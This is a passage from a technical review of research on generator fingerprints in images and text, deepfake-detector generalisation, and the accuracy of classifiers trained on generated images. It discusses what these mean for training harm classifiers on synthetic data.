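The evidence is spread throughout the image. You et al. kept only the central 16 × 16 pixels of each picture, retrained the classifier, and still got 99.78% accuracy. Accuracy also stayed high when they kept only the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, and fell noticeably only when they kept just the very lowest frequencies.

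Traces did not distinguish every pair of models. Classifiers separated the smallest and largest members of the EDM2 family with only 57% to 75% accuracy, even though the larger model produces better images. By contrast, Yu and colleagues almost perfectly separated ten GANs that differed only in their starting values. You and colleagues suggest that models with the same design and training method learn similar distributions. They did not test autoregressive generators, and the newest models Mandelli and colleagues tested date from 2024, so neither study covers the image generators of late 2026.

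### Traces in text

A language model samples each word from a probability distribution, and that distribution differs between models. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

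They then altered the answers to find out which features mattered, and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the layout, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
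| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Most of the signal is in the vocabulary, since the classifier did well even when the words were in random order. ChatGPT used "certainly", "such as" and "overall" more often, while Claude used "according to" and "based on" more often. Even common words such as "the" and "and" were noticeably rarer in Claude's answers. The models also opened their answers differently, and a classifier given only the first token (a word or part of a word) was right about half the time. Layout helped too, because ChatGPT used bold text and headings where Claude tended to use plain lists.

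After GPT-4o mini paraphrased the answers, a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the original model 91.4% of the time. What a model includes, and in how much detail, must therefore be part of its trace. This is a problem for developers who hope to disguise generated examples by having a second model rewrite or translate them. However, Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each test, so their result leaves open whether one trained on the original answers might do much worse on paraphrases.

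Different versions of one language model can also leave different traces. Sun and colleagues correctly distinguished answers by Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, from answers by its version without chat training 96.8% of the time. Answers by a version with its safety training removed may also be distinguishable from the standard version's.

A model can also pick up traces from another model's output. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on answers from Llama and one on answers from Gemma, a classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. When they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling those two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. A held-out generator may therefore be a weak test if its developers trained it on output from the generator that supplied the harm classifier's training examples.

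For a harm classifier that must work on human writing, the relevant comparison is between human and generated text. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports results for a simple classifier that counts short sequences of letters, words and parts of speech. Its AUROC for telling human from generated text was 1.00 for the model BLOOMZ and 0.99 for ChatGPT, but only 0.64 for a model from Cohere. Both studies used text that models wrote in response to ordinary prompts. Generated user requests, which prompt filters train on, are shorter and may contain less evidence of their source.

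### What survives a harm classifier's preprocessing

Text changes little before it reaches a classifier, so most of the generator's traces survive. Images change more. For example, many versions of CLIP, the frozen network used in several harm classifiers, accept only 224 × 224 pixel images, and shrinking a picture to that size can destroy the periodic peaks.

A row of 224 pixels can hold at most 112 cycles of a repeating pattern. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide, a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels has 1,024/8 = 128 cycles, so careful resizing to 224 pixels removes it. A pattern that repeats every 16 pixels has only 64 cycles and can survive. Mandelli and colleagues found the 16-pixel pattern in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux 1.1 Pro. In a picture 512 pixels wide, even the 8-pixel pattern has only 64 cycles and can survive.

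Compression also hides traces, but the effect depends on whether the classifier trained on compressed images. Yu and colleagues damaged their test images in several ways, then fine-tuned the network on images with the same kind of damage. These are the results for the ten GANs and real faces:

| Damage to the images | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | – |
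| JPEG compression | 8.8% | 88.0% |
| Added noise | 9.1% | 93.0% |
| Blur | 49.6% | 97.2% |
| Cropping and enlarging | 46.8% | 98.3% |
| Random combination, including changed lighting | 19.3% | 72.6% |

JPEG compression lowered the original network's accuracy to chance but did not erase the fingerprints. Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern with bedroom images from five sources. When they compressed about half of the images, accuracy was 71.9% for a network trained on clean images and 94.8% for one trained on similarly compressed images.

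If a developer trains a harm classifier on images compressed in the same way as the platform's, the classifier risks learning whatever traces remain. If the training images are uncompressed, it may learn traces that the platform's compression then hides. A classifier that treats those traces as a sign of danger could then miss an unsafe upload, even one from the generator it trained on.

Real and generated images still differ when shrunk to sizes too small to hold the original pixel pattern. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (Rafi, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) shrank 256 × 256 pictures of faces and trained new classifiers at each size. At 16 × 16 pixels, the best classifier still separated real faces from StyleGAN2's 86.2% of the time and from a latent diffusion model's 73.7% of the time. A row of 16 pixels can hold only 8 cycles, far too few for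 a pattern that repeats every 4 or 8 pixels of the original. Classifiers given only a map showing the position of hair, skin and other parts also beat chance, with accuracies of 68% to 76%. So the generators must also get the shape and arrangement of faces slightly wrong.

Rafi and colleagues reduced each picture of an everyday object to a single pixel of its average colour and could still tell Stable Diffusion 1.5's output from photographs 67.8% of the time. The newest generator they tested was a 2023 version of Midjourney, so current ones may match photographs more closely.

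A frozen network discards some evidence of the source but not all of it. You et al. trained linear classifiers on features from two frozen networks, MAE and MoCo v3, to separate ImageNet photographs from images generated by U-ViT-H/2. Accuracy was 91.7% with MAE's features and 77.4% with MoCo v3's, compared with 99.95% for a ResNet-50 trained in full. These results may not carry over to CLIP, which learned from captions and may keep different information. Training only a small head on a frozen network therefore gives some, but probably not complete, protection against faint traces.

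### Traces and visible style

The rough test for telling a trace from a style difference was whether a different prompt would remove it. Sun and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts for four open language models. Asking for one paragraph of at most 100 words lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text without formatting lowered it to 91.4%. Length and headings are therefore matters of style that a developer can largely control. The remaining habits of wording and content behave like traces, even though a reader could notice some of them.

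In images, the periodic peaks are clearly traces, because changing the description of the subject doesn't remove the decoder's pattern. Average colour and composition are harder to classify, because a prompt can change them but a generator may also favour certain colours or arrangements whatever the prompt. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) proposes studying such cases by comparing each photograph with images generated from the same photograph or its caption. Since the subject is nearly the same, the remaining differences are more likely to come from the generator.

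Resizing and compression weaken faint pixel patterns but leave a painterly look intact, so preprocessing makes a classifier even more likely to use visible style as a shortcut than a faint trace. Broad features such as CLIP's do not prevent this. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, warns that these features can replace one shortcut with another when content or style predicts the label.

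Faint patterns are also harder to learn. When Frank and colleagues cut the training data in their five-source test from 500,000 images to 100,000, the accuracy of a small network working on pixels fell from 99.0% to 85.8%. The same network working on frequencies lost only half a percentage point, but harm classifiers normally receive pixels. A classifier trained on only 800 pictures, like MultiHeaded, is therefore much more likely to learn a visible style than a periodic pattern in the pixels.

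## What do deepfake detectors show about traces when the generator changes?

A deepfake detector labels a picture, video or recording as real or fake, meaning that an AI model generated or altered it. Developers train it on examples labeled this way so that it learns to recognize the traces a generator leaves, regardless of the subject. A harm classifier is supposed to judge the subject, but it may learn the generator's traces by accident if its training examples are synthetic. A detector's failures on new generators therefore show how a harm classifier would fail if it relied on traces alone.

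### "Real" as the default class

Early results were encouraging, because a detector trained on one generator could also detect images from some others. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a detector on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from a single GAN, ProGAN. They tested it on eleven generators, ten of which it had not seen in training. They measured average precision, which depends only on how the detector ranks the images and would be 50% for guessing. The detector scored 96.3% on StyleGAN, whose structure is similar to ProGAN's, but only 72.2% on BigGAN and 67.0% on GauGAN.

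Randomly blurring and compressing many of the training images raised the scores on BigGAN and GauGAN to 88.2% and 98.1%. But it lowered the score on a model that sharpens low-resolution photographs from 93.6% to 63.9%, and on face swaps from 98.2% to 66.3%, probably because the blur hid fine detail that the detector had used to identify those images. The average over all eleven generators barely changed. Training on more varied subjects helped more, raising the average from 81.3% with two categories of object to 91.4% with sixteen.

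All eleven generators enlarge images through convolutional layers, so their traces were probably similar. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) tested the same kind of detector on generators that work differently.

| Generator | Real images labelled real | Generated images labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN (GAN) | 98.6% | 62.9% |
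| GauGAN (GAN) | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| LDM (latent diffusion) | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided (diffusion) | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E (autoregressive) | 99.6% | 4.9% |

On LDM, Guided and DALL-E, the detector labelled almost every image real. Its overall accuracy was 51% to 52%, about what random guessing would give.

To find out why, Ojha and colleagues plotted the network's internal features for images from ProGAN and from a latent diffusion model, along with the photographs each model was trained on. ProGAN's images formed one tight cluster, and the other three sets formed a second, looser one. The detector had learned to recognise ProGAN's images but had learned little about photographs, so "real" had become what they call a "sink class", which takes in anything without a trace like ProGAN's. They suggest that a repeating pattern is easier to learn than all the ways a picture can be real, and is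 enough on its own to fit the training data.

They also found that the diffusion models' images lacked the clear repeating patterns seen in the GANs' images. But Corvi and colleagues found regular peaks in images from latent diffusion models, so the traces were probably different or fainter rather than absent.

A harm classifier could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer trains one on unsafe images from a single generator and safe images that are all photographs, and it learns only the generator's trace. It would then in effect treat any image without that trace as safe. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 unsafe images, of which 100 come from that generator, 400 from newer generators and 500 from cameras. If the classifier flags all 100 from its own generator and the rest at roughly the rates in the table (4% for new generators and 0.4% for photographs), it catches 100 + 16 + 2 = 118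 of them. Its recall is 12%, although it would score close to 100% on a test set built like its training set.

A missing trace also lowers recall when the classifier uses content as well. In the earlier worked example with graded evidence, the classifier could recognise any generated image. Suppose instead that it recognises only one generator's trace. An unsafe image from a new generator lacks that trace, so it gets the same source weight as a photograph, −2.94. The classifier therefore treats the unfamiliar source as evidence that the image is safe, although it should carry no weight. Recall is then 99% on unsafe images from the training generator but 55% on equally blatant ones from a new generator.

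A classifier can also default to "unsafe". If a developer generated only the harmless examples and used real images for the harmful ones, the generator's trace would indicate safety, and the classifier would tend to flag images without that trace.

To address this, Ojha and colleagues used features that had not been trained to separate real images from fakes. They left CLIP frozen and trained a single linear layer on its features, again with ProGAN as the only generator. On unseen diffusion and autoregressive generators, this was about 23 percentage points more accurate than the older detector. Giving each image the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set raised the gain to about 26 points. The older detector could not match these results even when the researchers chose its threshold using the test images.

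This result is also relevant to harm classifiers that put a small head on frozen CLIP features, because it shows that those features contain information about an image's source that a linear head can use.

### How much detectors lose

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the most realistic measurements in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. They collected 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or submitted to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, during 2024. They ran published detectors on this collection and compared the scores with those on the detectors' original test data. The table shows the results for the image detectors. UFD is Ojha and colleagues' linear layer on CLIP.

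| Image detector | AUROC, original test data | AUROC, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Recall on fakes, Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 99.9% |
| DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 87% |
| NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 29% |

On average, AUROC fell by 45% for images, 50% for video and 48% for audio. Changing the threshold would not fix these image detectors, because they had lost almost all ability to rank fakes above real images.

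NPR labelled most fakes as real, as the sink-class account predicts, but UFD labelled almost everything as fake. UFD still had an F1 of 0.77, but a detector that labelled every image as fake would get the same score, because about 63% of the images were fake.

New generators do not explain the whole loss. People often sent items to TrueMedia.org because they could not tell whether the items were real, so the collection is probably harder to classify than a random sample. It also contains material that is rare in laboratory data, such as text overlays and videos in which only some faces are fake. Comparing videos within the collection isolates the generator's effect better. Two detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models. After Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned the detectors on part of the collection, which included other diffusion videos,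 the gap narrowed to 5.4%.

Fine-tuning on 60% of the collection raised the audio detectors' AUROCs to between 0.88 and 0.92. The best fine-tuned image detector reached only 0.73, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to the small number of images. The best commercial image detector had an AUROC of 0.90. Almost everything it flagged was fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

Detectors also have trouble with newer generators. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on harmless images from two diffusion models and five image-generating multimodal language models. One detector, AIorNot-SigLIP2, recognised more than 81% of the images from each diffusion model, but only 60.0% from the multimodal model VILA-U and 47.8% from Janus, another multimodal model. The gap was smaller for DE-FAKE, which did well on all seven generators.

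A detector trained on one forgery technique can rate real faces as more likely to be fake than faces forged with another technique. In *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Xception, a standard image network, to detect face reenactment, which transfers one person's expressions to another person's face. Its AUROC was 0.998 on reenacted faces, 0.862 on swapped faces, 0.677 on fully generated faces and 0.377 on edited faces. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually gave real faces higher "fake" scores than edited ones.

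### Training on many generators

If a detector fails because it has learned only one generator's trace, training it on more generators should help. Park and Owens (2024) tested this in *Community Forensics* by training detectors on 2.7 million images from about 4,800 generators, most of them variants of Stable Diffusion that hobbyists had shared online. They then evaluated the detectors on 21 held-out generators, including commercial ones such as DALL·E 3 and Midjourney.

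| What the detector trained on | Accuracy | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN, whole network (Wang and colleagues) | 51.3% | 0.537 |
| ProGAN, frozen CLIP (Ojha and colleagues) | 54.0% | 0.592 |
| 140 generators, 140,000 images | 56.2% | 0.764 |
| 8 generators, 1.4 million images | 81.8% | 0.912 |
| About 4,800 generators, 2.7 million images | 89.2% | 0.987 |

The number of generators is not the only thing that matters, since the detector trained on eight did far better than the one trained on 140. The eight were mostly diffusion models, like many of the test generators, and supplied ten times as many images. The detector trained on 140 generators also ranked images much better than its accuracy suggests, so its threshold was probably set wrong.

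In a more controlled experiment, Park and Owens isolated the effect of variety by keeping the training set at 100,000 images while varying the number of generators from 3 to 3,333, all of them latent diffusion models. The detector's performance improved steadily with the number of generators and began to level off beyond about 1,000. It also improved on images from GANs, although the training set included none. Training on different kinds of generator also helped. A detector trained on images from 19 hand-picked models of several kinds did about as well on commercial generators as one trained on more than twice as many images from 4,763 latent diffusion models. Combining the two training sets worked better still.

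Park and Owens also found that training the whole network worked better than freezing it, which seems to contradict Ojha and colleagues. The number of generators in the training set may explain the difference. If there is only one, a fully trained network can fit the labels using that generator's trace. With thousands, no single generator's trace accounts for many of the labels, so the network has to find something the generators share.

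Leng and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale. When they trained DE-FAKE only on real photographs and Janus's images, it was nearly perfect on Janus and poor on the other generators. When they trained it on all seven generators, accuracy exceeded 90% on every one. Most of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from gaps in the training data, and the new images contained traces a detector could learn.

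Training on more generators could backfire in a harm classifier. If all the unsafe training images are generated and all the safe ones are real, adding generators teaches the classifier to recognise generated images in general. It would catch more unsafe images from new generators, but it would also flag more safe ones and still miss unsafe photographs. Variety helps a deepfake detector because its task is to recognise generated images. A harm classifier also needs safe and unsafe training images that come from the same sources in similar proportions.

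### Removing what is specific to one technique

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tried to make a detector generalise without collecting data from more generators. They first trained a linear probe to predict, from the detector's features, which technique had made each fake. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds a matrix's most important directions, to extract the few directions in the probe's weights that best separated the techniques. A detector that used only those directions did nearly as well as before on the kind of forgery it had trained on, but its performance fell sharply on other kinds, so the directions contained much of the shortcut.

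The researchers suppressed these directions in two ways. One works during training. If g is the gradient, the signal that tells the network how to change its features, and the columns of U are the directions to suppress, the method replaces g with g − αUUᵀg. This removes a share α of the part of the gradient that lies along those directions. It worked best with about three directions and α near 0.7. The other method leaves the finished detector's weights alone and dampens the neurons that both influence the verdict and respond strongly to the technique. These are the AUROCs for Xception trained on reenacted faces:

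| Version | Reenacted faces | Swapped faces | Generated faces | Edited faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.998 | 0.862 | 0.677 | 0.377 |
| Suppression during training | 0.997 | 0.869 | 0.761 | 0.674 |
| Dampened neurons | 0.997 | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.907 |
| Both | 0.992 | 0.846 | 0.740 | 0.764 |

The jump from 0.377 to 0.907 did not occur in other networks. Dampening neurons raised a ResNet's AUROC on edited faces only from 0.403 to 0.406 and made almost no difference in an EfficientNet. Suppression during training was more reliable and raised the ResNet's AUROC to 0.605. That is still poor, but the method barely reduced performance on forgeries like those in the training data.

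They observed that Xception's features grouped the fakes by technique, although its training labels were only "real" and "fake". A network can thus learn to tell sources apart in more detail than its labels require, which matters for harm classifiers whatever the remedy.

### Detectors that learn the subject or the file

Detectors can also make the opposite mistake and rely on what a picture shows, or how it was saved, instead of on traces. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) explains that when developers collect real and fake images from different places, the two sets differ in content, size and file format, and a detector can use any of these differences to tell them apart. For example, if most of the fakes were portraits and most of the photographs were landscapes, a detector could do well by recognising faces.

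A developer can keep a detector from relying on an image's subject, size or shape by making each fake from a real image. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) passed photographs through the autoencoder (the encoder and decoder) of a latent diffusion model, skipping the denoising steps that normally create new content. Each fake is a near-copy that matches its original in all three features, so the detector has to use the decoder's trace to tell them apart. Skipping the denoising also means that producing the fakes takes much less computation.

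*Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the experiment. The detector recognised images from generators that use the same autoencoder but performed poorly on images from others. The paper also notes that a detector can learn the trace even from randomly generated images and their reconstructions. A detector can therefore learn traces without relying on what the images show, but those traces may still be specific to one family of generators.

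Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, used Stable Diffusion to generate new versions of real images, changing some of the content for variety. They report better and more robust detection across 27 generators, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. But pairing real images with generated versions does not remove every bias. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* argues that a detector trained on reconstructions becomes tied to the artifacts of the reconstruction process. It proposes adding a second kind of fake to the training set, made with a GAN that restores degraded images.

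It is unclear how much the pairing matters in a large, varied dataset. Park and Owens trained detectors on generated images and real ones from either matching or different collections, and found only marginal differences in performance. They suggest that strict matching may matter less when there is enough data. Rajan and colleagues' method is therefore most useful to someone with only a few generators to learn from.

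A detector can also pick up subject matter from the pretrained network it is built on. In *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied detectors built on CLIP, whose features mainly reflect what a picture shows. They fine-tuned CLIP to detect fake faces, then measured how much more similar its features were for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. An ideal detector would ignore identity, so this gap should be small. Fine-tuning narrowed it slightly on the collection used for training, from 0.333 to 0.317, but widened it on two unfamiliar collections, from 0.385 to 0.398 and from 0.392 to 0.413.

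Shuai and colleagues also found the directions in frozen CLIP's features that best separate one person from another, and measured what share of each picture's feature vector, by squared length, lay along them. In all three collections, the share was higher on average for pictures the detector got wrong than for those it got right. This is only a correlation, because difficult pictures could have weaker traces and also be misclassified more often.

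They then subtracted part of the identity information from frozen CLIP's features and trained a linear classifier on what was left. A feature vector f becomes f − λUUᵀf, where the columns of U are the identity directions, so λ = 0 changes nothing and λ = 1 removes the identity component completely. At the best settings, scores on the two unfamiliar collections rose from 66.4 to 67.8 and from 65.7 to 67.0. These gains are small, so in this test identity explains little of the detector's trouble with new data.

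Removing more subject information did not always help, because the directions that carry it can also contain useful evidence of forgery. Shuai and colleagues model this trade-off. If λ is the fraction of subject information removed, S is the added loss from leaving it all in, and C is the added loss from removing it all, the expected loss is roughly (1 − λ)²S + λ²C plus a constant. This is smallest at λ = S/(S + C). For example, if S is three times C, the best choice is to remove 75% of the subject information.

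The full method applies this idea inside the network. A frozen copy of CLIP processes each image alongside the copy being trained. Singular value decomposition of the frozen copy's features gives 64 directions that should mainly represent content. In the last four layers of the trainable copy, the method subtracts part of the features along those directions, and it subtracts more when an image's features lie mostly along them. A detector trained this way on only ProGAN's images and matching photographs averaged 97.3% accuracy over 19 test sets from other sources, compared with 94.6% for the best earlier method.

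That is a large improvement on the 2019 detector, and it shows that a network trained on one generator's images can learn more than that generator's trace. But results on laboratory collections may overstate the improvement. UFD's AUROC was also 0.94 on such data, and it fell to 0.56 on the images in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*.

A generated picture's subject can also affect how detectors score it. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) found in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that some detectors trained on benign pictures gave explicit generated images lower "fake" scores than safe ones. One detector's average score was 87.6% for safe images and 79.9% for explicit ones.

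### Where the comparison breaks down

A deepfake detector can use only the differences between real and generated images. If those differences change, it may have no valid evidence left, which is why AUROCs in the wild can fall almost to 0.5. A harm classifier can also use the harm itself. A wound still looks like a wound whether the image comes from a new generator or a camera, so a classifier that has learned to recognise wounds can still do so when the traces change. The drop in detector performance is therefore closer to a worst case for harm classifiers than to a prediction of how they will perform.

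Another difference is that a harm classifier's developer can balance the sources across the labels, which a deepfake detector's developer cannot do because the detector's label is the source.

Detectors also work in conditions that make faint traces easier to find. Wang and colleagues trained on 720,000 images and cropped the test images to 224-pixel squares without shrinking them, which preserves fine pixel patterns. Harm classifiers that shrink the whole picture or train on far fewer examples are less likely to learn such patterns.

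Training a harm classifier is most like training a deepfake detector when all of the unsafe examples are generated and all of the safe ones are real, because renaming the labels would turn the same images into a training set for a detector. Even then, the classifier could fit most of the labels by recognising the harm, and experiments on detectors cannot show whether it would learn to use the harm or the generator's traces.

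## How well do ordinary image classifiers trained on generated pictures recognise real ones?

Classifiers trained on generated pictures recognise real ones much less accurately than classifiers trained on photographs. For broad classes such as cats or barns, generator traces seem to cause only a small part of this gap, and most of it comes from what the generated pictures show. Object recognition is good for separating the two causes because people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a cat.

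In most of these experiments, all the training pictures come from the same generator, so a network can't use the generator's traces as a shortcut to the label. The traces can still reduce accuracy on real pictures by altering the details the network uses to recognise an object. If a picture's source also predicted its label, that shortcut would add to the losses in accuracy described here.

### Generated pictures against the photographs behind them

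Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images, so a developer who needs pictures of a particular aircraft can either generate them or search the collection directly. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches. For the generated set, they used a language model to write varied captions for each class and Stable Diffusion 1.5 to turn the captions into pictures. For the real set, they retrieved LAION images whose captions named the class or whose CLIP features were close to it. They kept the 30% of each set that best matched the class name, then fine-tuned the same CLIP model on each set separately.

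Their main measure was linear probing, which freezes the fine-tuned network and trains a new last layer on the benchmark's own photographs. It shows how useful the network's features are. These are the results for telling aircraft types apart:

| Images used to fine-tune CLIP | Accuracy on real aircraft |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
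| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

Reaching 72% accuracy took about 33 times as many generated pictures as retrieved photographs. Adding generated pictures to the full set of retrieved photographs lowered accuracy.

Training on generated pictures helped most on the aircraft benchmark. On ImageNet, car models and flowers, it lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy (its accuracy without a new last layer). Retrieved photographs matched or beat generated pictures on all five benchmarks.

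Developers of harm classifiers often can't retrieve real pictures of the harm, and Geng and colleagues accept that generated data remains useful when the originals are unavailable. Their comparison still helps those developers judge how much a generated picture contributes to training.

### Adding traces to real photographs

Geng and colleagues tested how much of the gap is due to generator traces by adding these traces to the retrieved photographs. They added random noise to each photograph, then removed it with Stable Diffusion's denoising steps, which kept roughly the same scene but introduced the generator's traces. A setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls the amount of noise. The generator redraws only fine detail at low γ and most of the picture at high γ. They fine-tuned CLIP on the altered photographs at ten values of γ.

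On aircraft types, accuracy fell at every value of γ, even the lowest. On ImageNet it held up until γ reached about 0.5. Photographs altered at γ = 0.5 had heavy traces but still showed the right number of engines. On aircraft, they gave lower accuracy than untouched photographs (82.7%) but significantly higher accuracy than fully generated pictures (68.7%), so traces can't explain the whole gap. From γ = 0.6 upwards, the engines and wheels started to come out wrong, yet the altered photographs still beat the generated pictures. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because the altered photographs kept the composition of a real one.

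In this test, noise destroys real detail while the generator adds its traces, so either could have lowered the accuracy. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) ran a gentler version in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, passing photographs through a generator's autoencoder alone, as Rajan and colleagues did to make near-copies for training detectors. They then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 100,000 of these pictures, from 200 ImageNet classes, and tested it on ordinary photographs. The last column below divides the drop in accuracy from the autoencoder by the drop from fully generated pictures.

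| Generator | Trained on photographs | Trained on photographs after the autoencoder | Trained on generated pictures | Autoencoder's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 73.0% | 70.5% | 45.5% | 9% |
| SDXL | 73.0% | 69.7% | 30.5% | 8% |
| Flux-dev | 73.0% | 70.6% | 19.3% | 4% |

In this setting, the decoder's traces account for only two or three of the 27 to 54 percentage points of accuracy lost. All the generator's traces together probably account for more, because the denoising steps leave traces too. But the small figure agrees with Geng and colleagues' finding that ImageNet classes tolerate fairly strong alteration.

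In the same experiment, Stable Diffusion's autoencoder cut the network's accuracy from 51.6% to 37.6% when the network received only the fine detail in each picture, but only from 64.5% to 63.1% when it received only the coarse content. The autoencoder's traces do much less damage to a network that can use shape and colour than to one that depends on fine detail.

### Newer generators can make worse training data

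Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025 and found that pictures from the newer ones tended to train worse classifiers, even though generated pictures look far better than they did in 2022. This table shows results for five of the generators, using classifiers trained on pictures made from the class name alone.

| Generator | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on new pictures from the same generator |
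|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures was nearly perfect on other pictures from that generator but misclassified about nine in ten real photographs. A developer who used the second column to choose among the five generators would pick the one whose classifier did worst on real photographs.

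The main cause seems to be a lack of variety. When prompted with only a class name, newer generators tend to produce much the same picture each time, with the object sharp and centred against a plain or blurred background. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured variety with "coverage", the share of real images that have at least one generated image close by in CLIP's feature space. Classifiers performed better when their training images came from generators with higher coverage. Replacing the class names with detailed captions of real photographs raised coverage, and it raised accuracy most for the generators whose classifiers had done worst.

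Changing the prompts recovered part of the loss, so that part must come from style or coverage gaps rather than traces left by the generator. However, better captions helped very little when a network saw only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and so had to judge by texture.

An earlier study, *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (Wang, Schmedding and Huber, 2024), also attributed most of the accuracy loss to content (which scenes and combinations occur at all), rather than to appearance (such as unrealistic textures) or quality (distortions such as a two-headed fish). On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a classifier trained on pictures from StyleGAN-XL scored 99.8% on those pictures but 78.9% on real ones. A classifier trained on real pictures lost no accuracy on generated ones, scoring 96.3% on real pictures and 98.7% on StyleGAN-XL's. The study concluded that the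 generated pictures were well formed but too easy, because the generator had left out rare cases such as a cat in water.

The evidence for that ranking is weaker than it looks, because Wang and colleagues assumed that a generator trained on real pictures has no appearance gap, but such generators do leave traces. These traces could also produce the same one-way loss, because a classifier trained on generated pictures may rely on a cue that photographs lack, while one trained on photographs relies on cues present in both kinds of picture. The autoencoder experiment supports the same conclusion better because it holds content fixed.

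Newer generators do not always produce worse training pictures. In *DermaFlux* (2026), classifiers trained only on pictures from a new skin-lesion generator beat classifiers trained on the same number from an older generator built on Stable Diffusion. The ranking of generators can also change with the task. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), an object detector scored 54.9 out of 100 when trained only on synthetic images from Qwen, and 30.0 when trained only on those from Flux.2 Dev. The paper attributes Flux.2's low score to generation artifacts that real images don't have. So a generator that does badly when given only class names may do better when it starts from an existing image. The traces it leaves may then matter more, because less of the content is missing.

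### How many generated pictures replace a real one?

In *SynthCLIP*, Hammoud, Itani and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models from scratch on generated pictures with generated captions. A model trained on 8.8 million of these pairs reached 18.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 33.6% for a model trained on the same number of real pairs. Training on 30 million generated pairs raised accuracy to 30.5%. Averaged over all the tasks they tested, the 30-million-pair model matched the model trained on real pairs, using about 3.4 times as much data.

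That ratio is much lower than the 33 that Geng and colleagues found for aircraft, and there is no reason to expect one exchange rate. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) fitted a formula for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using a generator trained on the same images as the classifier. If a developer has B real images, the number G of generated images that would help as much as R more real ones is roughly

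G/B ≈ 0.97^(B/13,000) × (38.45^(R/B) − 1).

The larger the improvement sought, the more generated images it takes to match each additional real one. With 13,000 real images to start from, it takes about 5,600 generated images to match the effect of adding 1,300 more real ones, or about four for each. Matching the effect of adding 13,000 takes about 472,000, or about 36 for each.

Generated data has an advantage where real data lacks examples. Hammoud and colleagues picked ten classes that they could not find in the captions of the real dataset. Their model, trained on generated data, scored 60.0% on these classes, compared with 44.2% for the model trained on the same number of real pairs. This is encouraging for rare harms, provided that the generator can depict them.

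A modest amount of real data can also greatly improve a model trained on generated data. Fine-tuning the 30-million model on a million real pairs or fewer was enough for it to overtake the model trained on all 8.8 million real pairs. Fine-tuning it on the full 8.8 million raised its ImageNet accuracy to 37.9%, higher than training on either kind of data alone.

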